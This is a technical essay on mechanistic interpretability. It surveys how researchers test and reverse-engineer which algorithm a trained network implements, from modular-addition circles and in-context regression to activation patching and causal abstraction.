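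The benchmark also specifies which earlier tokens a solver needs at each step, and measures how much of the model's attention goes to them. For addition, that share fell from 0.138 to 0.078 on the longer numbers. This could mean that the model had learned a method only for short numbers, or that a sound method received too little of the information it needed because a longer input spreads attention over more tokens. When the model reversed strings, its wrong answers had about half as much attention on the needed tokens as its right ones, but in the register task they had about twice as much.

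Success far outside the training range is usually more informative. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) trained transformers of four sizes, and all reached 100% accuracy on inputs up to length 12. By length 50 the three smaller ones were close to chance, while the largest was still perfect at length 1,000. The largest could hardly have achieved this with a list of cases specific to short inputs, but the result is little help in identifying which of the methods that work at any length it uses.

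Many networks generalise to some kinds of new input but not others. In *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*, Wang, Westover and Zhao first trained a transformer to give the distance between vertices 1 and 2 in graphs with 3 to 15 vertices. They then fine-tuned it, using only graphs with up to 7 vertices, to give the distance from vertex 1 to other vertices on the shortest path between vertices 1 and 2. In graphs of up to 15 vertices, the mean squared error was 0.10 for targets numbered 3 to 7 and 0.15 when any vertex on the path could be the target. It was between 47 and 73 when the target could be off the path, although a shortest-path algorithm would handle those targets in the same way.

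This error does not settle whether the network learned such an algorithm, because the special number that stands for "no path" probably causes much of it. Even in graphs with at most 7 vertices, the error was 61, so answers were typically off by about 8, while no real distance in such a graph exceeds 6. The fine-tuning used only targets that vertex 1 can reach, so it did not train the network to use that number for other targets. Testing reachable and unreachable targets separately would show how much of the failure is about distances. Wang and colleagues also built a transformer by hand that searches outwards from each vertex, so the architecture can implement a general method. They tried to find out what their trained network does instead, but found it too large and complicated to understand.

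### Endlessly many rules fit any set of answers

No finite set of tests can rule out every alternative. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He describes someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When asked for 68 plus 57, this person should answer 125 if they had meant addition all along and 5 if they had meant quus. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person determines which one they meant.

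Listing how a person would answer every other question can't settle which rule they are following, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Kripke makes the same point about machines. A calculator can break down, and we call its output a malfunction because we compare it with the program its designer intended. Nobody intended a particular program for a trained network, so exactly the same answers can be described as a weighted sum with a faulty input or as a different rule followed perfectly.

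The usual reply is to prefer the simplest rule that fits. Addition is simpler than quus, and a weighted sum is simpler than the same sum with an added rule to answer A whenever a weight is 12. A limit on memory can give an objective reason for this preference. The shortest-path network has 550,433 32-bit parameters, or about 18 million bits. Wang and colleagues estimate that a table of answers for every 15-vertex graph in their set-up would need about 6 × 10^18 bits, so the network can't be storing one.

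That excludes a complete lookup table, but a few dozen shortcuts would fit easily. Simplicity, like description length, depends on the language. If "quus" were a basic word and "plus" were not, addition would be the rule that needs an exception. Training also may not favour the rules that people find short. Kripke objects that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses but can't tell us what the hypotheses are. This objection is less serious for a network than for a person's meaning, because two mechanisms can differ in ways that an experimenter can measure inside the network. But the tester still has to specify how the mechanisms would differ internally before asking which rule is simpler.

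### A case where outputs matched several algorithms

One case researchers have studied is in-context linear regression. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the input, without any change to the network's parameters. Here, each example pairs a list of numbers x_i with the result y_i = w · x_i. The weights w are hidden and change between prompts. The network has to predict w · x for a new x.

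Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on this task with 20 hidden weights (*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, 2022). Its error was close to that of least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, where least squares makes no error, and 0.0006 with 40. When they restricted the examples to one region of the space and put the new x in another, the error was still only 0.004 after 40 examples, which counts against a method that copies the answers of the nearest examples. When the data varied much more in some directions than in others, the network did worse, and its error stopped improving after about 10 examples.

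von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism. Gradient descent starts with a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error. If the guess starts at zero, one step of size η on N examples leads to the prediction

(η/N) · Σ y_i (x_i · x)

An attention layer without softmax can compute one step of gradient descent directly, with x_i · x as the score and y_i as the value. A trained layer of this kind matched that step almost perfectly, even on inputs larger than those in training. Its parameters also matched the construction, up to rescalings that don't change the output.

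This is much better evidence than a similar error rate, but the name "gradient descent" is still partly a choice. Garg and colleagues had used a simple baseline that multiplies each x_i by its y_i, averages the results to estimate w, and takes the dot product with x. Apart from the constant η, that is the same formula, so for a single layer "one step of gradient descent" and "an average of the examples" describe the same computation. The two descriptions differ only with more steps, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings on simplified layers to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

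Akyürek et al. (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, found that the algorithm that best matched a network depended on the network's depth and the noise in the data. The best match shifted between gradient descent, exact least squares and ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used the same set-up as Garg and colleagues and argued that the transformer had not learned gradient descent. The final answers couldn't be used to distinguish the serious candidates, because all of these algorithms end up at the least-squares solution. The researchers instead trained a new output step for each layer and compared the intermediate predictions with successive steps of each algorithm. From layer 3 to layer 9, each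 layer made about as much progress as three steps of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match this. On data where some directions varied much more than others, gradient descent took 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer transformer did about as well as 21 steps of Newton's method.

Even so, Fu and colleagues do not claim that the network runs Newton's method. BFGS, another curvature-based algorithm, showed the same steady correspondence with the network's layers, and they mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent also reached a speed similar to Newton's method. Comparing layers therefore rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer but leaves a family of faster methods possible.

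Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, doubt that standard transformers really run any of these algorithms. When they made the numbers to be predicted 10 times larger than in training, a 12-layer transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10^8, while gradient descent stayed about as precise as before. Adding layers also stopped helping. Networks with 32 and 64 layers had about the same error, roughly a million times what gradient descent can reach.

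This rules out an exact implementation of gradient descent or Newton's method, but not one that uses approximate multiplication, which would fail in much the same way as the approximate squares in the previous section. Liu and colleagues found that transformers struggle to learn precise multiplication, and proved that a single softmax attention head can't square its input exactly for every value. So the argument is now partly about how exact a computation must be to count as a given algorithm.

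### Comparing a model with reference predictors

More recent work starts from an explicit list of candidate algorithms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences that each came from one of K Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of four ideal predictors. Two estimate the next state from the sequence alone, by counting either single states or pairs. The other two use single states or pairs to work out which of the K training chains produced the sequence, then look up that chain's probabilities.

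The two kinds of predictor differ most clearly on sequences from new chains, where looking up a stored chain gives poor predictions. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them. Networks trained on more chains learned to count pairs, which works for any chain, but those trained on fewer than an estimated 7,000 would eventually switch to memorising if training continued. With 94 chains, some networks memorised and others counted pairs, even though they differed only in their random starting values, so the architecture and training data were not enough to tell which algorithm a particular network had learned.

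In this experiment, the outputs identify the predictor well, with some exceptions. Early in training on many chains, the network resembled both single-state predictors because both gave every state nearly the same probability. The outputs are less useful for identifying the mechanism. The networks that counted pairs looked up earlier occurrences of the current state and read what came next. Gibson and colleagues show that a different mechanism, which averages information about all the pairs into one vector and then decodes it, can reach the same ideal predictions if the vector is large enough and the training chains are varied enough. They could tell which mechanism a network used only by examining its attention patterns and circuits.

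Pre-trained language models are harder to match to a list of known algorithms. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state produces visible symbols with certain probabilities. Across 75 settings, with up to 4,096 symbols of context, they measured how far each language model's predicted probabilities were from those of several known algorithms. No algorithm matched throughout. They ruled out one, which explicitly estimates the hidden process by repeated refinement, and kept three classes. Two predict from a short window of recent symbols, and the third builds an estimate from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples.

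How well the outputs separated the candidates depended on the setting. In two contrasting settings, Dai and colleagues compared a language model with a window method that adds up a separate contribution from each recent symbol, with the frequency-based method, and with a bigram predictor, which uses only the latest symbol. When the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, all three methods came close to the best possible predictions, so predictions that closely matched one also closely matched the others. When the symbols were noisy and the hidden state changed slowly, the language model's predictions came close to those of the window method after 64 symbols, while the other two predictors still lagged behind at 4,096. That favours the window method in this setting, but only over those two alternatives. The researchers then examined and changed the model's activations to find out whether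 it computes anything like the window method.

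## What researchers found when they read trained networks

Tests on well-chosen inputs can rule out many algorithms, but they usually leave several possible. Researchers then try to work out by hand how the network reaches its answers, which they call reverse engineering. They look for regular patterns in the embeddings and attention, ask what calculation would use those patterns, and write that calculation out as an algorithm. They check the algorithm with ablations, which remove or flatten a component to see how the output changes.

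Interpretability has worked best on small networks trained for a single mathematical task. Even there, careful researchers have interpreted the same kind of network differently.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, meaning it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but kept failing on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, after which it got nearly all of them right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

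The team first analysed the embeddings with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. They found only six frequencies of any strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. Each frequency k places a number a on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113.

Circles are useful here because adding modulo 113 is the same as adding angles. Once the angles pass a full turn, the count starts again from zero. Two standard identities give the position of the total:

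cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The network can use these to score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other. On a single circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. But each frequency arranges the numbers around its circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that scores high on one circle usually scores low on another. Adding the scores from five circles therefore widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

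This was still a guess based on the embeddings, so Nanda and colleagues looked for each step in the rest of the network. The matrix that maps the MLP's activations to the output scores used almost only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the formula for the total explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP's activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple combination of sines and cosines at one frequency.

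The ablations supported the same account. When the researchers deleted everything in the MLP's activations except the ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they deleted only those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. These results are strong evidence for the proposed algorithm because the experiments tested its predictions about both what the network needs and what it can do without.

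At several points in training, the team removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs and measured how much worse it did on its training examples. Up to about pass 1,400, the network was memorising and did not use the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it depended on them more and more, although its loss on new pairs hardly moved. The general algorithm was already present, but memorised answers spoiled the results on new inputs. The test score jumped only after the penalty on large parameters had removed the memorised answers. Someone who tested the network at pass 9,000 would have seen it fail on new pairs and might have wrongly concluded that it contained no general rule.

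### One task, several algorithms

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same results for networks of other depths and for other prime numbers. But later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks can add in a different way. They called the algorithm above the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both begin by placing the numbers on circles. The Clock then uses attention to multiply coordinates, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies on the opposite side, in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints are on the line that joins 3 and 9. Each possible total has its own line through the centre, so the network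 only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. This requires only averages and absolute values, not multiplication, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

The Pizza has a weakness. If two numbers are opposite each other, as 3 and 9 are, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre too, although the totals differ. This shows up in the scores:

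Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle. Several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders compensate for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. The trained network can therefore answer every pair correctly, and its answers alone don't show which algorithm it uses.

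Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza in networks that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score for an answer responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the responses match, while in the Clock they generally differ. Distance irrelevance measures how much the score of the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b. A low value means the score depends heavily on that difference, as the Pizza formula requires. The researchers also deleted all but three circles from the embeddings.

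| Measurement | Transformer with constant attention | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Likely algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

A formula can fit a network's scores fairly well even when the network does not use that algorithm. When the team isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%, although this network does not use the Clock. Before anyone had thought of the Pizza, researchers could have taken the 75% as moderate support for the Clock.

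Zhong and colleagues could move networks between the Clock and Pizza algorithms by blending constant attention with learned attention. The change was sharp, but some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Most of the networks they trained fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles closely enough to meet the team's strict criterion. Others placed the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and how those networks add is mostly unexplained.

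*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers, much as these networks combine partial information from several circles. Whether to count one algorithm or two depends on the purpose. One is enough to explain why the networks need several circles, but the distinction matters for predicting which sums the networks would do worse on if a circle were damaged, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

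Researchers can also miss an algorithm by analysing a network in the wrong coordinates. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed much messier than networks that add, because their embeddings contained every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform designed for addition. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of some single number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. This matches the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. Under a transform based on the exponents, the embeddings contained only a few frequencies, as they do in networks that add, and the network was found to multiply by adding exponents on circles. The earlier failure to find a simple algorithm was therefore weak evidence that none existed.

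### Two readings of the same kind of network

A dispute about networks that combine permutations is closer to the choice between a weighted sum and a set of branches. A permutation of five items is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn. It is simpler than a transformer, with embeddings, one hidden layer of ReLU units and an output matrix.

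Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such a network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation by a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In their account, the embeddings store the matrices, the hidden layer multiplies them, and the output layer compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. The circles in the addition networks are a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

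Their evidence was good by the standards of the field. Two sets of matrices, called the sign and standard representations, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. When the team kept only that part of the scores, the test loss fell by 70%. The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used 17, exactly the number the two representations need.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the set-up and reached what they call "completely different conclusions". They noticed that the input to nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values, and concluded that each neuron was testing a simple fact about the answer. Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves item 5 to place 1. The permutation that acts first moves item 5 to some intermediate place, which sets one of the neuron's inputs to −4,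 −2, 0, 2 or 4. The other permutation moves the contents of some place to place 1, which sets the other input to one of the same five values. Training has matched the values so that the two inputs sum to zero if and only if the two places are the same.

A ReLU unit outputs zero whether its total is zero or negative, so a partner neuron does the same calculation with the signs reversed. If both output zero, item 5 has ended up in place 1. There are 25 such facts, one for each combination of item and place, and together they identify the permutation. This looks much more like a list of yes-or-no tests than like matrix multiplication.

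Much of the evidence fits both readings. A 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones can show where a permutation sends each of five items. The 25 facts are the entries of this table, which is also a matrix representation made up of the standard representation and a constant part. Embeddings that store the table therefore also store the standard representation. The output scores do little to distinguish the readings either. In the standard representation, a candidate answer's score is the number of items it puts in the same place as the right answer, minus one. A network that checked places one at a time and added up the matches would produce the same pattern.

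The two readings differ in what the neurons do with their inputs, so choosing between them requires evidence about that. This favours Stander and colleagues, who explained the particular values that enter each neuron. Chughtai and colleagues could extract the product matrix from the hidden layer, but one would expect that to be possible with 25 yes-or-no tests as well. Stander and colleagues concluded that even in so simple a setting "it is incredibly difficult to do interpretability research" and be confident of the result. Later researchers have tried to settle the matter with accounts whose accuracy they can verify mathematically.

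A correct reading of one network may also not apply to another. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks from different random starting values and found that the networks learned different representations, and in different orders.

A network can perform an operation perfectly and still show no sign of having learned a law that the operation obeys. Every group of permutations includes the identity, which leaves everything in place, so combining it with any permutation gives that same permutation. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues left some elements out of the training inputs, then tested whether the trained networks could combine those elements with the identity. None could do so reliably. The researchers could not tell whether the networks had never learned the law or the tests had failed to detect it.

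The test was probably too hard to be informative. Each element had its own embedding, and if an element never appears as an input, training never adjusts its embedding to carry useful information. The network would fail on that element whether it used a general rule or a list of cases. The digit 3 in the two-flats example has the same problem.

### A network that learned weighted sums

The best example of a trained transformer that relies on weighted sums comes from number theory. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained two-layer transformers to tell whether an elliptic curve, defined by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, has rank 0 or 1. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many points whose coordinates are fractions or whole numbers, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many.

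The network does not see the equation. It receives 128 numbers called traces. For a prime p, the trace a_p is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve when one does all the arithmetic modulo p. Number theorists already had a rule of thumb for estimating the rank from traces, the Mestre–Nagao sum:

S = (1/log B) · Σ a_p · (log p)/p, over the primes p below B that do not divide the curve's conductor (a number attached to each curve)

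For large B, this is close to ½ if the rank is 0 and close to −½ if the rank is 1. It is a weighted-sum rule with the same weights for every curve, so it is easier to implement than the choice between two flats.

Konda used 62,298 curves and trained 50 networks, which averaged 98.7% accuracy on curves of rank 0 and 99.5% on curves of rank 1. Many test curves had the same traces as a curve in the training data, so memorising could have helped. But the network Konda studied in detail was still 98.9% accurate on test curves with no close relative in the training data.

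The network's second MLP has 512 neurons. Konda ranked them by how well each one separates rank-0 curves from rank-1 curves, and fitted a simple classifier to the activations of the top 20. Given a random curve of each rank, the classifier orders the pair correctly 99.2% of the time. Of these 20 neurons, 17 fire mainly for rank 0 and three mainly for rank 1. The network signals rank 1 mostly through a lack of activity in these neurons, which together add an average of 9.71 to the rank-0 side for curves of rank 0 but only 1.19 for curves of rank 1.

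To find out what makes a neuron fire, Konda fitted its total input as a weighted sum of the traces at prime positions. These fits explained 81% to 89% of the variation. For the top neuron, the fitted weights had a Spearman correlation of 0.997 with the Mestre–Nagao weights and a Pearson correlation of 0.952. Spearman compares only the order of the weights, while Pearson also takes their sizes into account. Two others of the top five neurons matched the order equally well, and the remaining two matched it loosely, with Spearman correlations of 0.59 and 0.65.

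The reported correlations are good evidence that the neuron computes a weighted sum with shrinking weights, but they do not establish that it found the Mestre–Nagao weights in particular. Apart from the primes 2 and 3, the Mestre–Nagao weights shrink as p grows, so any weights that shrink steadily will have nearly the same order. Over the 31 primes below 128, weights of 1/√p have a Spearman correlation of 0.9996 with the Mestre–Nagao weights and a Pearson correlation of about 0.97, both higher than the neuron's. Weights of 1/√p are a natural alternative because Konda divides each trace by 2√n before the network receives it. A neuron that gave every prime position the same weight would therefore appear to weight the original traces by 1/√p.

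It is also unclear how much of the network's answer depends on these neurons. The 99.2% comes from a classifier that Konda fitted afterwards. With the network's own output weights, the figure for 20 neurons is 95.6%, and the ten neurons with the largest output weights all lie outside the group. Konda reports that ablating one neuron in the circuit moved the output by only 0.026. Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with formulas and ran the rest of the network as usual, and doing the same here would be much more informative than ablating one neuron. The network also does better than the rule of thumb, which orders about 95% of pairs correctly, so it can't be computing only one Mestre–Nagao sum. Konda suggests that it combines 20 such sums with different emphases and thresholds.

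### How language models do arithmetic

Researchers disagree more about large language models, which learn arithmetic along with everything else. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) describes the view of Nikankin and colleagues (2025) that models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules that together usually give the right answer, and not with an exact algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues studied the four basic operations and found neurons that respond to narrow patterns, such as an operand in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, much like the Clock algorithm. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two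 parallel paths in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the approximate size of the total and one for its last digit.

These accounts could all be true of one model. For 47 + 38, an approximate path might place the total between 81 and 90, while a last-digit path might establish that it ends in 5. Only 85 fits both. A helix is a circle stretched along a line, so position along the line can represent the approximate size and the angle can represent the last digit. A neuron that fires for totals ending in 5 covers one part of the circle, and a neuron that fires for totals in the eighties covers one stretch of the line. A researcher would therefore find a collection of narrow patterns when examining the neurons one by one, and trigonometry when examining the shape they form together.

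The findings still conflict on whether the models learned an exact algorithm. If the neurons cover every last digit and every range evenly, their combined outputs amount to an exact method. If the coverage has gaps, the model should fail on particular classes of sum, and the gaps should predict which ones. Checking that prediction would be a better test than asking whether individual neurons look like heuristics. The studies also examined different models and operations, so the conflict may only reflect differences between the models.

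Sasaki and colleagues studied a related problem in seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. The models had to say which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. On a logarithmic scale the right answer depends on a sum:

margin = (difference between the logs of the numbers) + (difference between the logs of the units)

In a comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m, the first number is larger by 1.96 on a base-10 log scale, but the second unit is larger by 2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. All the models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero.

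As with the two flats, failure on close calls is weak evidence on its own, because a slightly inaccurate sum would also cause it. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model comparing metric lengths, the exact margin explained 69% of the variation in preference. Two yes-or-no cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. For close calls, the cues explained 76% and the margin only 2%. The margin was bound to do badly there, since it hardly varies among close calls. The cues' success is still informative, because a model that computed the exact margin would have no reason to lean towards one answer in a near-tie just because that answer contains the larger number.

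The researchers also changed the model's internal states, and could steer its answers more reliably through the difference in numbers and the difference in units than through the two lengths on a common scale. This is evidence against the idea that the model converts both quantities to the same unit and then compares them. The model could still be calculating exactly in some other way, because the two differences add up to the exact margin.

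Sasaki and colleagues call any cue a "heuristic" if it would sometimes give the wrong answer on its own. By that definition, each of the two products in the weighted-sum rule for the flats is a heuristic, since w1·d1 alone often gives the wrong answer, even though the sum of the two is always right. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the model adds graded amounts or only counts yes-or-no votes. The results on close calls suggest that it counts votes, at least in part.

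Sasaki and colleagues say that their analysis does not rule out exact computation, and that a model may contain both exact and heuristic methods. How a model computes its answer can also depend on how it is used. Another Qwen3 model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, often converted the units explicitly in the samples they examined.

### A clear mechanism for the wrong function

In Stephen Casper's challenge, researchers successfully read a network that had not learned the intended rule. The network, a one-layer transformer, receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and labels the pair 0 or 1. On a square grid with one point for each pair, the correct labels form bands and curved shapes. The network labels 98.6% of the points correctly.

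The two people who solved the challenge first froze the attention at its average values, and the network still gave the same label 92.9% of the time. Attention therefore did little more than add the two embeddings. They then found two directions in the resulting vector that nearly decide the label. Along each direction, the first number contributes one amount from a learned table and the second number contributes another. If the totals along both directions pass their thresholds, the network outputs 1.

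This is a branching rule, but each of its two conditions depends on a sum. The solvers tested it by taking everything that should not matter under their account and replacing it with values from other inputs. The network still got about 94% of the labels right, compared with 98.6% before. About half of the drop seems to come from treating each sum as only above or below its threshold, when the network makes some use of the exact amount.

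The learned tables are a compressed copy of the picture. They contain no formula for the curves, and the errors are concentrated along the curved edges, so the solvers argued that the network had never learned the original function. Casper accepted the solution and took it as evidence against the hope that networks generally discover the program behind their training data. One challenge can't establish that this hope is wrong, but it corrects for a bias in the other cases. Researchers usually choose tasks with a known, elegant solution, whereas here Casper chose the task and the solvers had no say.

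### Why single components mislead

The 28-unit network for the two flats shows that a careful reading of one component can mislead us about the whole. One of its units switches on when w1 + d1 is greater than 3. On its own, it looks like an if-statement about a quantity of no obvious interest, but the 28 units together compute the two products of the weighted sum. A researcher who described the units one at a time would report 28 thresholds and might well call them a bag of heuristics.

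Attention patterns can mislead in a similar way. When the weights are 5 and 1, the attention head that computes the exact weighted sum gives five-sixths of its attention to the heavier attribute. The remaining sixth makes the answer exact, but the pattern looks like the branching rule.

Attention in Konda's network indicated fairly well that primes matter, but it was a poor guide to which ones. Konda compared one head's attention with the causal effect of each position. To measure that effect, Konda replaced the internal state at the position with the state from a curve of the other rank and recorded how far the output moved. The prime 11 got the most attention of any position but was not in the top ten by causal effect. The prime 31 had the largest effect, although it got less than 1% of the head's attention.

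Wen and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reason for this. They studied transformers that process bounded Dyck languages, which are strings of correctly nested brackets with a limit on nesting depth. The textbook algorithm keeps track of the most recent unclosed bracket, which could appear in a network as a head that attends to that bracket. They proved that a single layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the whole network still solves the task, because other parts make up for it. Ordinary training also produced networks with very different patterns. Whether an attention pattern matches the textbook algorithm is therefore only weak evidence about whether the network uses that algorithm.

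Neurons may also be the wrong units to read. Because neurons and concepts don't match one to one, many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-describe activations as combinations of a few learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give an equally sparse description, and used them to trace circuits in language models. Neurons are therefore a more reasonable place to start than many had assumed, but researchers still need to work out what they compute together. In the addition network, for example, 433 of the 512 neurons each follow a single frequency, and none of them adds two numbers on its own.

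## Testing a candidate algorithm by swapping internal states

Someone can describe each part of a network correctly and still be wrong about what the network does with those parts. A more demanding test of a candidate algorithm is to change an internal state and see whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

The usual method is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace one internal state with the state the network computes at the same place for another input, the source. They then let the run continue. Because the replacement comes from a real run, they need to know where the network keeps a quantity, but not how it encodes that quantity.

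### What counts as a match

The candidate algorithm has variables of its own, such as "the product w2·d2" or "w1 is larger". An alignment map says which part of the network's activations stands for which variable, and translates the one into the other. Write N for the network, H for the algorithm and τ for the map. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call H a causal abstraction of N if the following holds for every input x and every intervention that sets some internal states I to values i:

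τ(N_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

On the left side, we change the network's state, let the network run and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the input and the change first, then run the algorithm. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every intervention that the map can translate.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement of this kind does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, the stricter version that Geiger and colleagues use, therefore assigns each variable of the algorithm to a separate block of the network.

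Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For n pairs of base and source,

IIA = (1/n) · Σ [N's answer after the swap = H's answer after the same swap]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

### Swaps for the two flats

The base input is w = (3,2), d = (1,−1), and the source input is w = (5,4), d = (1,−1). All three rules give the answer A for both inputs, so the outputs alone can't be used to distinguish the rules. The table shows each rule's prediction when a researcher copies one state from the source to the base.

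| Source | State copied into the base | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| w = (5,4), d = (1,−1) | The product w2·d2 | B, because 3 − 4 = −1 |
| w = (5,4), d = (1,−1) | "w1 is larger" | A, because it is true of both inputs |
| w = (2,3), d = (1,−1) | "w1 is larger" | B, because it is now false and the rule uses d2 |

If the answer changes to B in the first row, that is good evidence that the network adds up products. An unchanged A in the second row is poor evidence for branching, because copying a state that the network never uses would also leave the answer at A. The test in the third row avoids this problem by using a source for which the comparison gives the opposite result.

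Most swaps are much less informative than these. Suppose d is always (1,−1) and w1 is the larger weight in both inputs. There are 10 such pairs of weights, so there are 100 combinations of base and source. If a researcher copies w2·d2, the weighted-sum rule predicts A in 85 combinations, B in 5 and a tie in 10. A network that ignores the lighter attribute answers A every time. It does not use the weighted-sum rule, but it still matches the rule's prediction in 85 of the 90 combinations without ties, an IIA of 94.4%.

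A network can also fail the test even though it computes a weighted sum. The attention head described earlier gets the right sign by computing (w1·d1 + w2·d2)/(w1 + w2). The second attribute therefore contributes −2/5 in the base and −4/9 in the source. Copying that contribution gives 3/5 − 4/9 = 7/45, which is positive, so the answer stays A. If the researcher instead copies the attention score, log w2, the head computes new shares of 3/7 and 4/7 and outputs −1/7, so the answer changes to B, as the weighted sum predicts. The failed swap is evidence against one guess about where the product is, and the researcher would have to try other places before rejecting the algorithm.

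### Distributed alignment search

Trying every place by hand is slow, and the right one may not be a neuron or a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons are

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

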